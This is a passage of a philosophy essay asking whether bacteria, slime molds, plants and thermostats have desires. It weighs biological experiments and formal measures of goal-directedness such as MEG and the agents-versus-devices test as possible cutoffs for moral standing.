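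Endres (2026, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*) finds the work compelling but notes that it relies mainly on information theory rather than fully independent simulations of the cell's chemistry. He adds that an ideal cell would climb a chemical gradient only a few times faster, and that noise might help bacteria spread out and explore when food is patchy.

The measurements show that reliable success is weak evidence of an inner map or plan. A cell that at any moment is only slightly better than chance at telling whether it is heading toward food or away from it will still reach the food if it keeps going long enough. But a low information rate does not show that bacteria lack goals, since a dog with a poor sense of smell still wants food.

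Belief and desire are also hard to separate in a bacterium. Godfrey-Smith says that any choice of action has a factual side and an evaluative side, which we can usually separate in a person. Two hikers may agree that the path goes uphill but disagree about whether to take it. In *E. coli*, the same signal indicates that the concentration is rising and prolongs the run. Berg remarks that one might call this signal "happiness", and that his simulated cell looks like a bloodhound following a scent. The simulation applies a few rules about random numbers, so the resemblance is no evidence of desires like a bloodhound's.

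Godfrey-Smith thinks very simple forms of cognition exist almost everywhere in cellular life. If cognition just means using information about one's surroundings to guide behavior, bacteria clearly have it, and so do many machines.

### A slime mold in a maze

Slime molds are harder to dismiss, because they appear to solve problems. In *Maze-Solving by an Amoeboid Organism* (2000), Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth put pieces of *Physarum* into a small maze, where they merged into a single cell that filled every passage. The researchers then placed food at two points. Over the next eight hours, the slime mold withdrew from the dead ends and most of the longer routes, often leaving one thick tube along the shortest path between the food sources.

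The maze had two places where the route divided. The slime mold favored the shorter path where the alternatives were 33 and 41 millimeters long, but showed no clear preference where they were 44 and 45 millimeters long. The researchers described the result as a kind of "primitive intelligence".

The slime mold did not search the maze the way a rat would, since it already filled every passage when the food arrived. It only had to keep the right tube. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007) proposed a mathematical model of how it could do this. Fluid flows back and forth through the tubes, and tubes with more flow get thicker, while those with less get thinner. For a tube of length *L* with a pressure difference *p* between its ends, the flow is

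*Q* = *Dp*/*L*,

where *D* measures how easily fluid passes through. If the two tubes start out equally thick, the 33-millimeter tube carries about 1.24 times as much fluid as the 41-millimeter one. It therefore thickens, which lets it carry more still, while the longer tube shrinks.

The slime mold solves the maze through positive feedback, which enlarges a difference, whereas a thermostat's negative feedback reduces one. This feedback solves a problem that no single part of the organism represents. But a river does something similar when it breaks through a narrow neck of land and abandons a long bend. The maze result therefore gives us little reason to think that the slime mold desires to connect its food sources by the shortest route.

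In *Irrational Decision-Making in an Amoeboid Organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) offered *Physarum*, which tends to avoid light, a choice between richer food in the light and poorer food in the dark. It accepted some light in exchange for sufficiently rich food. But when they added a third, worse option, its preference between the original two could change.

This is like a diner who can't decide between the fish and the steak, then chooses the steak after hearing that the restaurant also serves a bad hamburger. The diner might be comparing the dishes with one another instead of giving each a fixed value. People and other animals also make choices like this, so Latty and Beekman's result suggests that such comparisons don't require a brain.

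A system can make trade-offs without having desires. A thermostat has only one set point and makes no trade-offs, but a building's control system might balance warmth against the price of electricity. If several heaters shared a limited supply of power, adding another could change how the system divided power among the rest. Similarly, food sources might compete for the slime mold's limited supply of material, and a third source might change the outcome. This explanation would need testing, but it shows why a humanlike pattern of choices need not come from anything like human choosing.

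*Habituation in Non-Neural Organisms* (Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) provides the best evidence that slime molds learn. To reach food, the slime molds had to cross a bridge containing a harmless concentration of quinine or caffeine, both of which they normally avoid. They crossed slowly at first, but after several days of repeated crossings they were about as fast as slime molds on a plain bridge. Those accustomed to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not simply become tired or less sensitive to everything. After two days away from the substance, they began avoiding it again.

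This is habituation, a decline in response to something that repeatedly turns out not to matter. It is one of the simplest forms of learning in animals. For example, someone who moves next to a railway eventually stops noticing the trains. It lasts for days, while the bacterium's adaptation lasts for seconds.

*Memory Inception and Preservation in Slime Moulds* (Boussard et al., 2019) suggests that such a memory may be the absorbed repellent itself. Slime molds that had become used to salt, a repellent, were still used to it after a month of dormancy. They had absorbed sodium and retained it while dormant. When the researchers made other slime molds absorb sodium for two hours, those slime molds also behaved as if they had become used to salt.

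Forcing salt into a slime mold has much the same effect on its behavior as letting it cross a salty bridge unharmed. The salt itself may therefore cause the change, rather than anything the slime mold learns from the crossing, such as that the bridge is safe. The change in behavior is real either way, and human memories also consist of physical changes.

### Listening flowers and gambling roots

Much of what plants do is plain error correction, such as a shoot curving upward after someone knocks over its pot. Veits, Khait and colleagues (2019) found a more unusual response when they played sounds to beach evening primrose flowers. Within three minutes of exposure to a recorded bee, or to artificial sounds at similar frequencies, the flowers' nectar had a sugar concentration of about 20 percent, roughly a fifth higher than in flowers exposed to silence or high-pitched sounds. The petals vibrated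 in response to the bee sounds, which suggests that the flower may work something like an ear.

When a bee flies past, the plant responds to a sign of an opportunity before the opportunity arrives. Engineers call this feedforward control. It differs from error correction because nothing has gone wrong. For example, a heating system with an outdoor sensor can detect a cold front and start the heater before the room cools.

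The primrose result is intriguing but needs more independent confirmation. In 2025, a team led by Francesca Barbero at the University of Turin reported at an acoustics conference that snapdragons also produced more nectar and sugar when the researchers played them the sounds of a pollinating bee. Even if many plants do this, evolution could have built in the connection between buzzing and sugar, so the flower need not expect a bee, just as the heating system does not expect snow.

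Peas seem to do something more sophisticated. In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) split each plant's roots between two pots. Both pots provided the same amount of nutrients on average, but one supply was steady and the other varied. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low, and more in the steady pot when it was high.

This is a sensible strategy. Someone who needs $20 for the last bus home does better to take a coin flip for $20 than a certain $10, but has less reason to gamble if they already have the fare. Biological theories predict that animals change their attitude to risk in this way, although the evidence from animals is mixed.

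But Dener and colleagues point out that the way roots respond to nutrients may explain the result more simply. Suppose a root grows by 0, 1 and 4 units at nutrient levels 0, 1 and 2. A steady supply at level 1 gives 1 unit of growth, while a supply that alternates between levels 0 and 2 gives an average of 2. At higher levels, extra nutrients might make less difference, so that the root grows by 8, 10 and 11 units at levels 4, 5 and 6. A steady supply at level 5 then gives 10 units, while one that alternates between levels 4 and 6 gives an average of 9.5. A root with this response would seem to change its attitude to risk even though nothing in the plant was tracking risk.

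Terrill and Veit's further examples include the Venus flytrap, which responds to repeated touches on its trigger hairs. Some researchers interpret this as counting, but a signal that builds up with each touch and fades between touches could produce the same behavior without representing the number of touches. A leaking bucket could similarly tip over when two cups of water are poured into it in quick succession.

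Germination is a better example of something feedback could not do. A seed that sprouts too early in spring may freeze, and one that sprouts too late may be shaded by its neighbors. Because a seed cannot reverse its sprouting, its success depends on responding to the right signs beforehand. But a fuse that detonates a firework at a certain height also works only once, so the stakes and the lack of a second attempt do not show that the seed decides in any rich sense.

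### A pea that learns?

Associative learning in a plant would be harder to explain away, because the plant would have acquired a connection that evolution had not supplied. In associative learning, an organism comes to treat one thing as a sign of another through its own experience, as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that food was coming.

Gagliano and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, claimed to have found associative learning in peas. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, where each plant had to grow into one of two arms. For three days, a fan blew before a light came on. The fan was in the same arm as the light for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The researchers then ran the fan alone. Most seedlings grew toward the arm where the fan's position predicted the light, even when that meant growing away from the fan. Untrained seedlings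 did not use the fan this way.

The comparison between the two groups is useful because a simple attraction to moving air might explain why a plant grows toward the fan, but not why a plant trained with the fan and light on opposite sides grows away from the fan.

But when Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, the effect did not appear (*Lack of Evidence for Associative Learning in Pea Plants*, 2020). Markel also had the results judged by someone who did not know how each plant had been trained, since it can be hard to tell which way a small seedling is growing, and a researcher's hopes may affect the answer. Gagliano and colleagues disputed whether Markel had reproduced the conditions their experiment required. One failed replication does not prove that peas cannot learn associations, but such a surprising claim needs more support than a result that another researcher could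 not repeat.

If the result holds up, it would matter more to the agency criterion than the maze or nectar results. Wilcox requires a state that works something like a belief. A plant that used a fan as a sign of light, and reversed its response when its training reversed the connection, would have a state that tracked a fact about its surroundings and changed with the evidence. It would be doing more than correcting errors, though we could still doubt that it desired light.

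### Where the evidence leaves the line

Of the three kinds of organism, slime molds have the best evidence of learning, but that evidence is of habituation, a simple form of learning. A habituated slime mold avoids quinine less strongly but is still trying to reach the same thing. If Kagan made learning of any sort the threshold for having desires, he would have to attribute desires to slime molds, and also to a phone keyboard that stops correcting a word its owner keeps retyping. If he required associative learning, evidence of habituation would not be enough to include slime molds, and peas would be in doubt until someone settled the dispute between Gagliano and Markel.

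There is less doubt about bacteria. *E. coli* swims toward food using a few seconds of memory and a well-understood feedback mechanism. That makes it more capable than a thermostat, but engineers routinely build such features into machines without supposing that the machines want anything.

Being able to describe the mechanisms of slime molds and plants is not enough reason to dismiss them. Neuroscientists may one day explain a dog's hunger in similar detail, and the dog would still want food. According to Terrill and Veit, critics of plant sentience often argue that simpler physiological explanations account for what plants do. A successful simple explanation counts against claims of hidden planning or feeling, because those claims were supposed to explain the behavior. It counts less against desires in Kagan's functional sense, since finding the mechanism could amount to finding the desire.

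## Whether formal measures supply a cutoff

If finding a mechanism could amount to finding a desire, looking inside a bacterium may never settle whether it wants anything. Some AI researchers have instead tried to measure agency from the outside, by how well we can predict a thing's behavior by assuming it has a goal. Defenders of the agency criterion could then say that everything above a certain score has moral standing, and nobody could accuse them of hand-picking what qualifies.

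### The intentional stance

These measures develop an idea from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we rely on what it is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Dennett thought we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

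*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses two extremes, a thrown stone and the part of the go-playing program AlphaGo that picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. Someone could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A mechanical description of the AlphaGo component would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

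The thermostat is on the borderline between these cases because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature drops below the set point, or as an agent that keeps the room close to the set point.

The Go example should worry defenders of the agency criterion more than the thermostat does. The intentional stance works very well on a Go program that never looks ahead, yet few people think deleting the program would wrong it.

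### Any behavior maximizes something

To turn the intentional stance into a measure, we have to say when attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior. This is hard because we can always invent a goal that fits the behavior. Economists and AI researchers describe goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Suppose a thermostat jams with the heater on. If we assign 1 to every outcome in which the heater stays on and 0 to all others, the jammed thermostat maximizes utility.

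In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that one could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. They also mention a well-known result about inferring goals from behavior, that any behavior is consistent with a utility function that assigns zero to everything, because all actions are then equally good.

One response is to ignore utility and look at where a system ends up. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes Alex Flint's 2020 definition, under which part of the universe is an optimizing system if it "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". A house with a working thermostat qualifies because it returns to about 20 °C after a cold night or a sunny afternoon. If the thermostat jams, the house no longer qualifies, because its temperature then follows the weather.

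A marble in a bowl also meets the definition. Kenton and colleagues add that the definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. This matters if agency is supposed to confer moral standing. In the first example, the optimizing system is the whole house, including the heater and the walls, so anyone asking whether the thermostat has standing needs a way to single it out.

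### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues deal with invented goals by making them compete with mechanical explanations. Suppose we have a record of everything a system observed and did. Let *A* be the probability of those actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have, and let *D* be their probability if it is a mere device, averaged over all the rules it might follow. If we start out undecided, Bayes' theorem gives

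*P*(agent | behavior) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The averaging prevents people from making their case with an explanation invented afterward. Almost any record will fit some rule, but if there are trillions of possible rules, each one starts with very little credibility.

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it. There were 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons and usually took a shortest route.

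When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. The agent explanation was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent explanation.

In the most revealing record, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. An observer who allows for agents that change their minds will conclude that the triangle is almost certainly an agent. From the same moves, an observer who assumes that agents stick to one goal will conclude that it is almost certainly a device.

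Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer's background knowledge. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base moral standing on that probability, because a creature's moral standing cannot depend on how much observers know about it. In the early 1960s, a biologist might have found *E. coli* easiest to predict by supposing that it was looking for nourishment. Today the biologist can use a short rule, which is that it tumbles less while the concentration of an attractant is rising. The rule also correctly predicts that Adler's mutants will swim toward a sugar they cannot use, while the supposed search for nourishment does not. So *E. coli* has probably become less of an agent by this measure since the 1960s, although the bacteria are much the same.

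A defender could reply that we should rely on an ideal observer who knows every possible explanation. Orseau and colleagues consider an observer who weighs every computer program that could describe a device, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. But some of these programs compute what an agent with a given goal would do and produce the same behavior. A device explanation can therefore match any agent explanation using a fixed number of extra bits, which limits how strongly the evidence can ever favor agency.

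If a measure of agency penalizes programs that take a long time to run, everything may start to look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the planning in agent explanations. One proposed correction is to count the length of each goal twice. That is a sensible adjustment to a measuring tool, but it would be strange for moral standing to depend on it.

### If actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach measures only what a system actually does. Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the goal is to stop the water, the rock achieves it perfectly, but only by accident. In a wider pipe, the rock would stay the same size and the water would flow past it. By contrast, a company that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

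They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. (A policy is a rule that connects what a system observes with what it does.) They illustrate this with a mouse standing on ice in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The mouse chooses a direction and goes that way three times out of four, but otherwise slips and goes the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

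0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will choose left, which again gives it a 70 percent chance of getting the cheese. A clockwork mouse will keep choosing right and get the cheese only 30 percent of the time.

Wilcox can use the same method to test which desires are final and which are only means to something else. If the mouse gets cheese wherever it goes, it has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. But if its movements do affect whether it gets cheese, it will adapt when the cheese's likely location changes, even if nothing further depends on getting the cheese.

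Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the machine on and leaves it running, even as the room gets colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. However, if the designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have wired the thermostat the other way around, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, for most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, they conclude that the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't.

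We can run a similar test on a bacterium. Suppose a mutation changes the shape of its filaments, so that turning them counterclockwise makes it tumble and turning them clockwise makes it run. It now tumbles more whenever it detects more food, and drifts away from the food it used to approach. Its feedback mechanism cannot correct this because it does not detect where the cell is going. The cell is therefore not an agent. But over many generations, cells with a second mutation that reversed the motors might find more food and leave more descendants. The bacterium would then be an agent if we counted evolution as part of the system, as the thermostat is when we count its designers.

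There is a good reason to leave a system's creation process out when judging its moral standing. A thermostat's designers already have standing, and considering the thermostat together with them gives it no standing of its own. Similarly, wiping bacteria off a kitchen counter does not wrong the natural selection that produced them. Kenton and colleagues often include the creation process because they want to detect goal-directed behavior in AI systems for safety, and a goal can be dangerous whether or not the system could revise its behavior after training.

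If we consider only the individual, this definition excludes thermostats and bacteria and includes a mouse that learns. The exclusion isn't arbitrary. If something would do the same thing whatever its actions led to, it is hard to believe that it acts for the sake of the results, and someone could accept this principle without having checked what it implies about bacteria.

The definition is less clear than it looks, though. Because of the receptor Aer, a food that stops supplying energy can stop attracting *E. coli*. We could say that the cell has changed its policy, because the food now has a different effect, or that it is still following its policy of going where its reactions run well and has only received a different reading.

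*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the general form of this problem. The method of Kenton and colleagues requires users to first sort the variables into ordinary ones and "mechanisms", which determine how the ordinary ones depend on one another, but it doesn't specify how to sort them. The paper gives two descriptions of essentially the same mouse, one with mechanism variables and one without, and the method identifies an agent only in the first.

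The other difficulty is that a very simple system can adapt. A hobbyist could spend an evening programming a thermostat to swap its "on" and "off" signals if the room has become colder ten minutes after it switched the machine on. This thermostat copes with the cooling machine, so it is an agent by the definition. Anyone who thought the original thermostat had no moral standing will think the same about this one.

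### How much better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's behavior by supposing it is optimizing a given utility function.

They also use a mouse as an example. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can tell which, and it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. They assume its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

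First we need to know what to expect from a mouse that wants cheese. We can't assume that it never makes mistakes, because then a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. So for each possible rate of success, MacDermott's group takes the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This avoids building in any assumptions beyond the goal. For a single choice, the policy makes the probability of each action proportional to

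exp(*β* × expected utility),

where *β* represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If *β* is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as *β* increases, its mistakes become rarer. If *β* is ln 2, going toward the cheese has a weight of 2 and going away has a weight of ½, so the predicted chance of going toward it is 2/(2 + ½), or 80 percent. This value fits the mouse best.

Next we score the prediction by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. On average, this is

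0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Someone who gave each direction a 50 percent chance would score ln ½, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores the full 0.69, because knowing its goal removes all our uncertainty about a two-way choice.

In general, for a policy *π* and a utility function *U*,

MEG*ᵤ*(*π*) = max E[ Σ ( ln *π′*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

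The sum covers all of the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the action the system takes, *n* is the number of actions available, and *π′*(*d*) is the predicted probability of *d*, given what the system could observe. E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the most random policy for each rate of success at *U*. The score is zero for random behavior and for any goal the system cannot affect.

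The measure would still be trivial if goals could concern the system's own actions, since any perfectly predictable system would then get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about something else, such as where the cheese ends up. Suppose the jammed thermostat's room needs heat half of the time. If the goal is to keep the heater on, the thermostat gets a perfect score. If the goal is to heat the room only when it is cold, the thermostat is right half of the time, which is no better than chance, so it scores zero.

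### A thermostat against a bacterium

We can use MEG to compare a working thermostat with a bacterium. The comparison is an illustration, not a result from MacDermott's group, and it treats each decision as a separate choice between two options.

If a thermostat always turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per decision. Suppose that at the end of each second, a bacterium either keeps running or tumbles. When it is heading toward food, it keeps running 60 percent of the time, and when it is heading away, it tumbles 60 percent of the time. Its score per decision is

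ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.020.

The thermostat therefore scores about 34 times as high as the bacterium for a single decision. But scores add up across independent decisions, so 35 by the bacterium have a slightly higher total score than one by the thermostat.

The figure of 60 percent is invented and probably too high. A cell that made one decision per second, using all of the hundredth of a bit that Mattingly and colleagues measured in a shallow gradient, would be right about 56 percent of the time and score about 0.007 nats per decision. It would need 97 decisions to exceed the thermostat's score for a single decision.

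The totals after an hour depend heavily on how often each system makes a decision:

| System | Correct decisions | Decisions per hour | Nats per decision | Nats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat deciding every minute | 100% | 60 | 0.69 | 42 |
| Thermostat deciding every second | 100% | 3,600 | 0.69 | 2,495 |
| Bacterium deciding every second | 60% | 3,600 | 0.020 | 72 |
| Bacterium deciding every second | 56% | 3,600 | 0.007 | 26 |

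The slower thermostat scores below the bacterium that is right 60 percent of the time and above the one that is right 56 percent of the time. The faster thermostat scores 60 times as high as the slower one, although it may keep the room no closer to 20 °C. Its higher score is no reason to think that it wants a warm room 60 times as much.

The score also depends on the number of options. If a heater has four power levels and exactly one is right at any given time, a perfect thermostat scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per decision. That is twice the score of a perfect thermostat that can only turn the heater on or off.

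### Where a threshold would fall

Among systems that choose between two options, no minimum MEG score for moral standing would exclude a thermostat without also excluding a person who picks the better option 90 percent of the time. The thermostat has the highest possible score for such a choice, while the person scores only 0.37. These are scores per decision, which a faster clock would not raise.

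Using the total instead would favor people, who make many complicated decisions in a lifetime, but it would also favor old thermostats. A thermostat that makes a decision every second accumulates about 22 million nats a year, so a newborn baby would have a far lower total than a thermostat that had been running for a year.

The underlying problem is that MEG measures how strong our evidence is that a system's success is not an accident. That evidence can be much stronger for a simple system than for one that matters morally.

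In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. The best policy scored 37.8 nats for goal-directedness when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when any of three squares would do. Both policies were optimal, but success at the easier task was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the goal. By the same reasoning, a rabbit in a field of clover would score lower for finding food than a rabbit in a desert, though it surely doesn't count for less morally.

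The three-square policy's score also depends heavily on which goal we assume. It rose to about 34 when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy's behavior. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its movements better than the official goal did.

MEG would be even less useful for deciding whose wishes should carry weight in Yudkowsky's procedure, which depends partly on how strong each wish is. Multiplying every utility by a million leaves the MEG score unchanged. This suits a measure of goal-directedness, because the units of utility are arbitrary, but it means the score doesn't measure how much a creature wants what it is pursuing.

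Reversing the utilities does not change the score either. A thermostat with crossed wires that heats only warm rooms scores 0.69 for keeping the room at 20 °C, because it fails too reliably for the failures to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score. Without that change, we could not tell from the score whether an open window thwarts the thermostat or helps it.

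They also prove a theorem that makes it hard to learn what a system wants for its own sake. Roughly, if a system can affect one thing only by affecting another, it will score at least as high for goal-directedness toward the nearer thing as toward the more distant one. For example, if a bacterium's swimming affects its survival only through the sugar it finds, its score for finding sugar will be at least as high as its score for surviving. A biocentrist who believes the bacterium's real goal is to stay alive can't confirm this by comparing the scores.

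### Goals and observers

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their best argument is that the same behavior fits many descriptions of a goal, some more specific than others, and it is hard to find a general way to choose among them. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger. Similarly, we could say that *E. coli* seeks nourishment, galactose, or whatever binds to a certain receptor.

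Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less convincing. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They infer that the definition of MEG is too permissive because it makes any agent goal-directed toward things it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse a score of zero, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in that grid. That is true, but it only means that no behavior there could provide evidence of wanting cheese.

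They also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when agents try to outguess each other, as when two mice compete for the same piece of cheese. This makes it hard in practice to measure goal-directedness in people, but it matters less for a thermostat, which doesn't compete with other agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would help, though it might seem more objective. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They suggest that systems can realize the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognizable trace. However, we can learn little about mice from this result, because the networks only learned to sort points into two groups, which barely counts as a goal.

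Abel and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a philosophical argument. They think we can measure agency only relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices about how to describe the system. One choice is where to draw its boundary. We could count the heater as part of the thermostat or as part of its surroundings. Another is what counts as adapting. A thermostat changes its output whenever the room gets too cold but never changes its rule, so it is adaptive only if we count changes in output. We also have to decide which goals are meaningful, and when a system is the source of its own actions.

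Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on what the model includes. If a model of a bacterium includes the sugar it finds but not its survival, their method could identify sugar as the bacterium's ultimate goal, even if it would have identified survival in a fuller model.

The natural reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still describe something real. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are real. Similarly, once we have chosen what to record about a house, there is a fact about which description predicts it best. We can predict the thermostat's behavior better by attributing some goals to it than others. For example, we can predict when the heater will come on more accurately by supposing that the thermostat aims at 20 °C than by guessing.

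Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose among frames by their power to predict or explain. Even Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, if people state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. So the measures can detect real patterns in behavior, and the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper somewhat exaggerates the problem.

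But this reply doesn't supply a cutoff for moral standing. A speed limit works because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road. If a high score in some frame were enough for moral standing, the jammed thermostat would have it, because it scores perfectly in a frame where its goal is to keep the heater on. If a being needed a high score in every frame, nothing would have standing, because some frames include only goals that the being cannot affect.

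We also cannot choose the frame that gives the best predictions. Someone with complete knowledge of physics and unlimited computing power could predict a thermostat, a bacterium or a human being without mentioning goals. Referring to goals helps us predict them because we know less and calculate slowly, which are facts about us and not about the beings whose standing is in question.

We would therefore need a moral reason to prefer one frame. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, for example, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) choose a definition of agency for a stated purpose. They want to know whether a system that follows only the laws of quantum mechanics could deliberate as people do when, say, they decide whether to walk or take the bus to work on a day when it might rain. So they require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to predict the results of different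 actions, and reliably perform the best one. Thermostats and cells do not come close to meeting this standard.

They do not claim that theirs is the only correct concept of agency, and they chose it to answer a question in physics. A philosopher who used it as a test of moral standing would have to explain why comparing possible futures before acting matters morally.

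## Whether mental capacities separate wishes from optimization

We could ask what mental capacities a being needs before it can wish for anything, instead of scoring its behavior from the outside. Philosophers of mind have proposed several such capacities, mostly to explain perception, learning or free will. They weren't trying to decide which creatures have moral standing, so they didn't choose these capacities just to exclude bacteria.

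### Trying and wishing

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the remark to introduce a simple theory that to want something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A bacterium that swims toward sugar wants sugar by this standard.

Anscombe was more cautious. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, points out that she was describing a sign of wanting, not saying what wanting is. In the same section of *Intention*, Anscombe added that only creatures with sensation can try to get something, and that they must in some sense know it is there. Whether a bacterium knows anything about sugar is part of the dispute.

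She contrasted wanting with idle wishing, in which a person does nothing to get the thing. The encyclopedia's examples include wishing that one had never been born, which no action could bring about. A bacterium hardly wishes in this sense. Anything in its chemotaxis that resembles a desire for sugar appears only in how it swims, and ends when something blocks its way.

Yudkowsky's procedure would have to include idle wishes, because a very capable machine could grant things that people now want but don't try to get, such as an end to aging. So a wish has to be a state that can exist without the behavior it would normally cause.

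The simple theory is also wrong about people. A woman can be disposed to stutter without wanting to. Many philosophers therefore prefer an account like Kagan's, in which desires and beliefs together produce action. This excludes the bacterium if it has no beliefs, but the account's defenders then have to explain what having beliefs requires.

Anscombe herself added a much stricter requirement. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), she thought we can make sense of a man's wanting something only if he sees it as good in some respect. That works for people, who can tell us what good they see in the things they want. But according to the encyclopedia, rats seem to want to get away from cats, although they probably don't represent anything as good.

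### Perceiving what is out there

A being arguably can't wish for a particular thing unless it can pick that thing out. Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) distinguishes perceiving a thing from merely registering its effects on the body's surface. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, perception depends on constancies, which are capacities to represent something as the same even when its effects on the senses vary. For example, a white shirt sends much less light to the eye in shade than in sunlight, but we see the same white shirt.

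Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light, so a visual system has to select one of them, and it can select the wrong one. Burge thinks talk of representation is useful because of this possibility of error. Saying that a thermostat or a plant represents its surroundings adds nothing to an account of how its parts respond to heat or light.

Burge also distinguishes being wrong from faring badly. An animal that often mistakes shadows for predators might do better than its neighbors because the running makes it strong, but its perceptions would still be inaccurate. This distinction matters for extrapolation, which corrects a being's mistakes rather than simply giving it whatever keeps it healthy.

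Burge doesn't require perception for agency, though. In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) reports that Burge attributes "primitive agency" to single-celled organisms such as paramecia and amoebae, because swimming and eating are things the whole organism does. The same reasoning seems to cover bacteria. Pollon objects that Burge uses "central behavioral capacities" to distinguish actions from passive behavior, such as shivering, but never explains what these capacities would be in a single cell. If Burge is right about agency, a bacterium could be an agent without perceiving what it swims toward.

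*E. coli* responds in the same way to equal proportional changes in concentration, which someone might count as a constancy. However, the proportion that stays the same is a feature of the stimulation itself, and the cell doesn't use varying stimulation to keep track of one lump of sugar.

Requiring perception doesn't exclude too many animals. Honeybees can recognize a flower's color in different light, and babies have some perceptual constancies from very early on. Burge criticizes other philosophers for making perception so intellectual that children and animals couldn't have it.

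But perception represents how things are, not how a creature would like them to be. A camera that tracks a face as it turns and moves into shadow has something like perceptual constancy, and it can misidentify a poster as a person, yet it has no wishes about the face. It is also unclear whether every wish needs perception. Wilcox, who thinks that agents must be sentient, considers a disembodied agent whose only desire is to solve arithmetic problems. If such an agent is possible, it could wish for a solution without being able to see or touch anything.

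### Learning from one's own past

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske asked when the information an inner state carries helps explain what a creature does. A thermostat's metal strip carries information about the temperature because it bends as the room warms. But it controls the heater because an engineer connected it to the switch, and nothing in the thermostat's own past made the connection.

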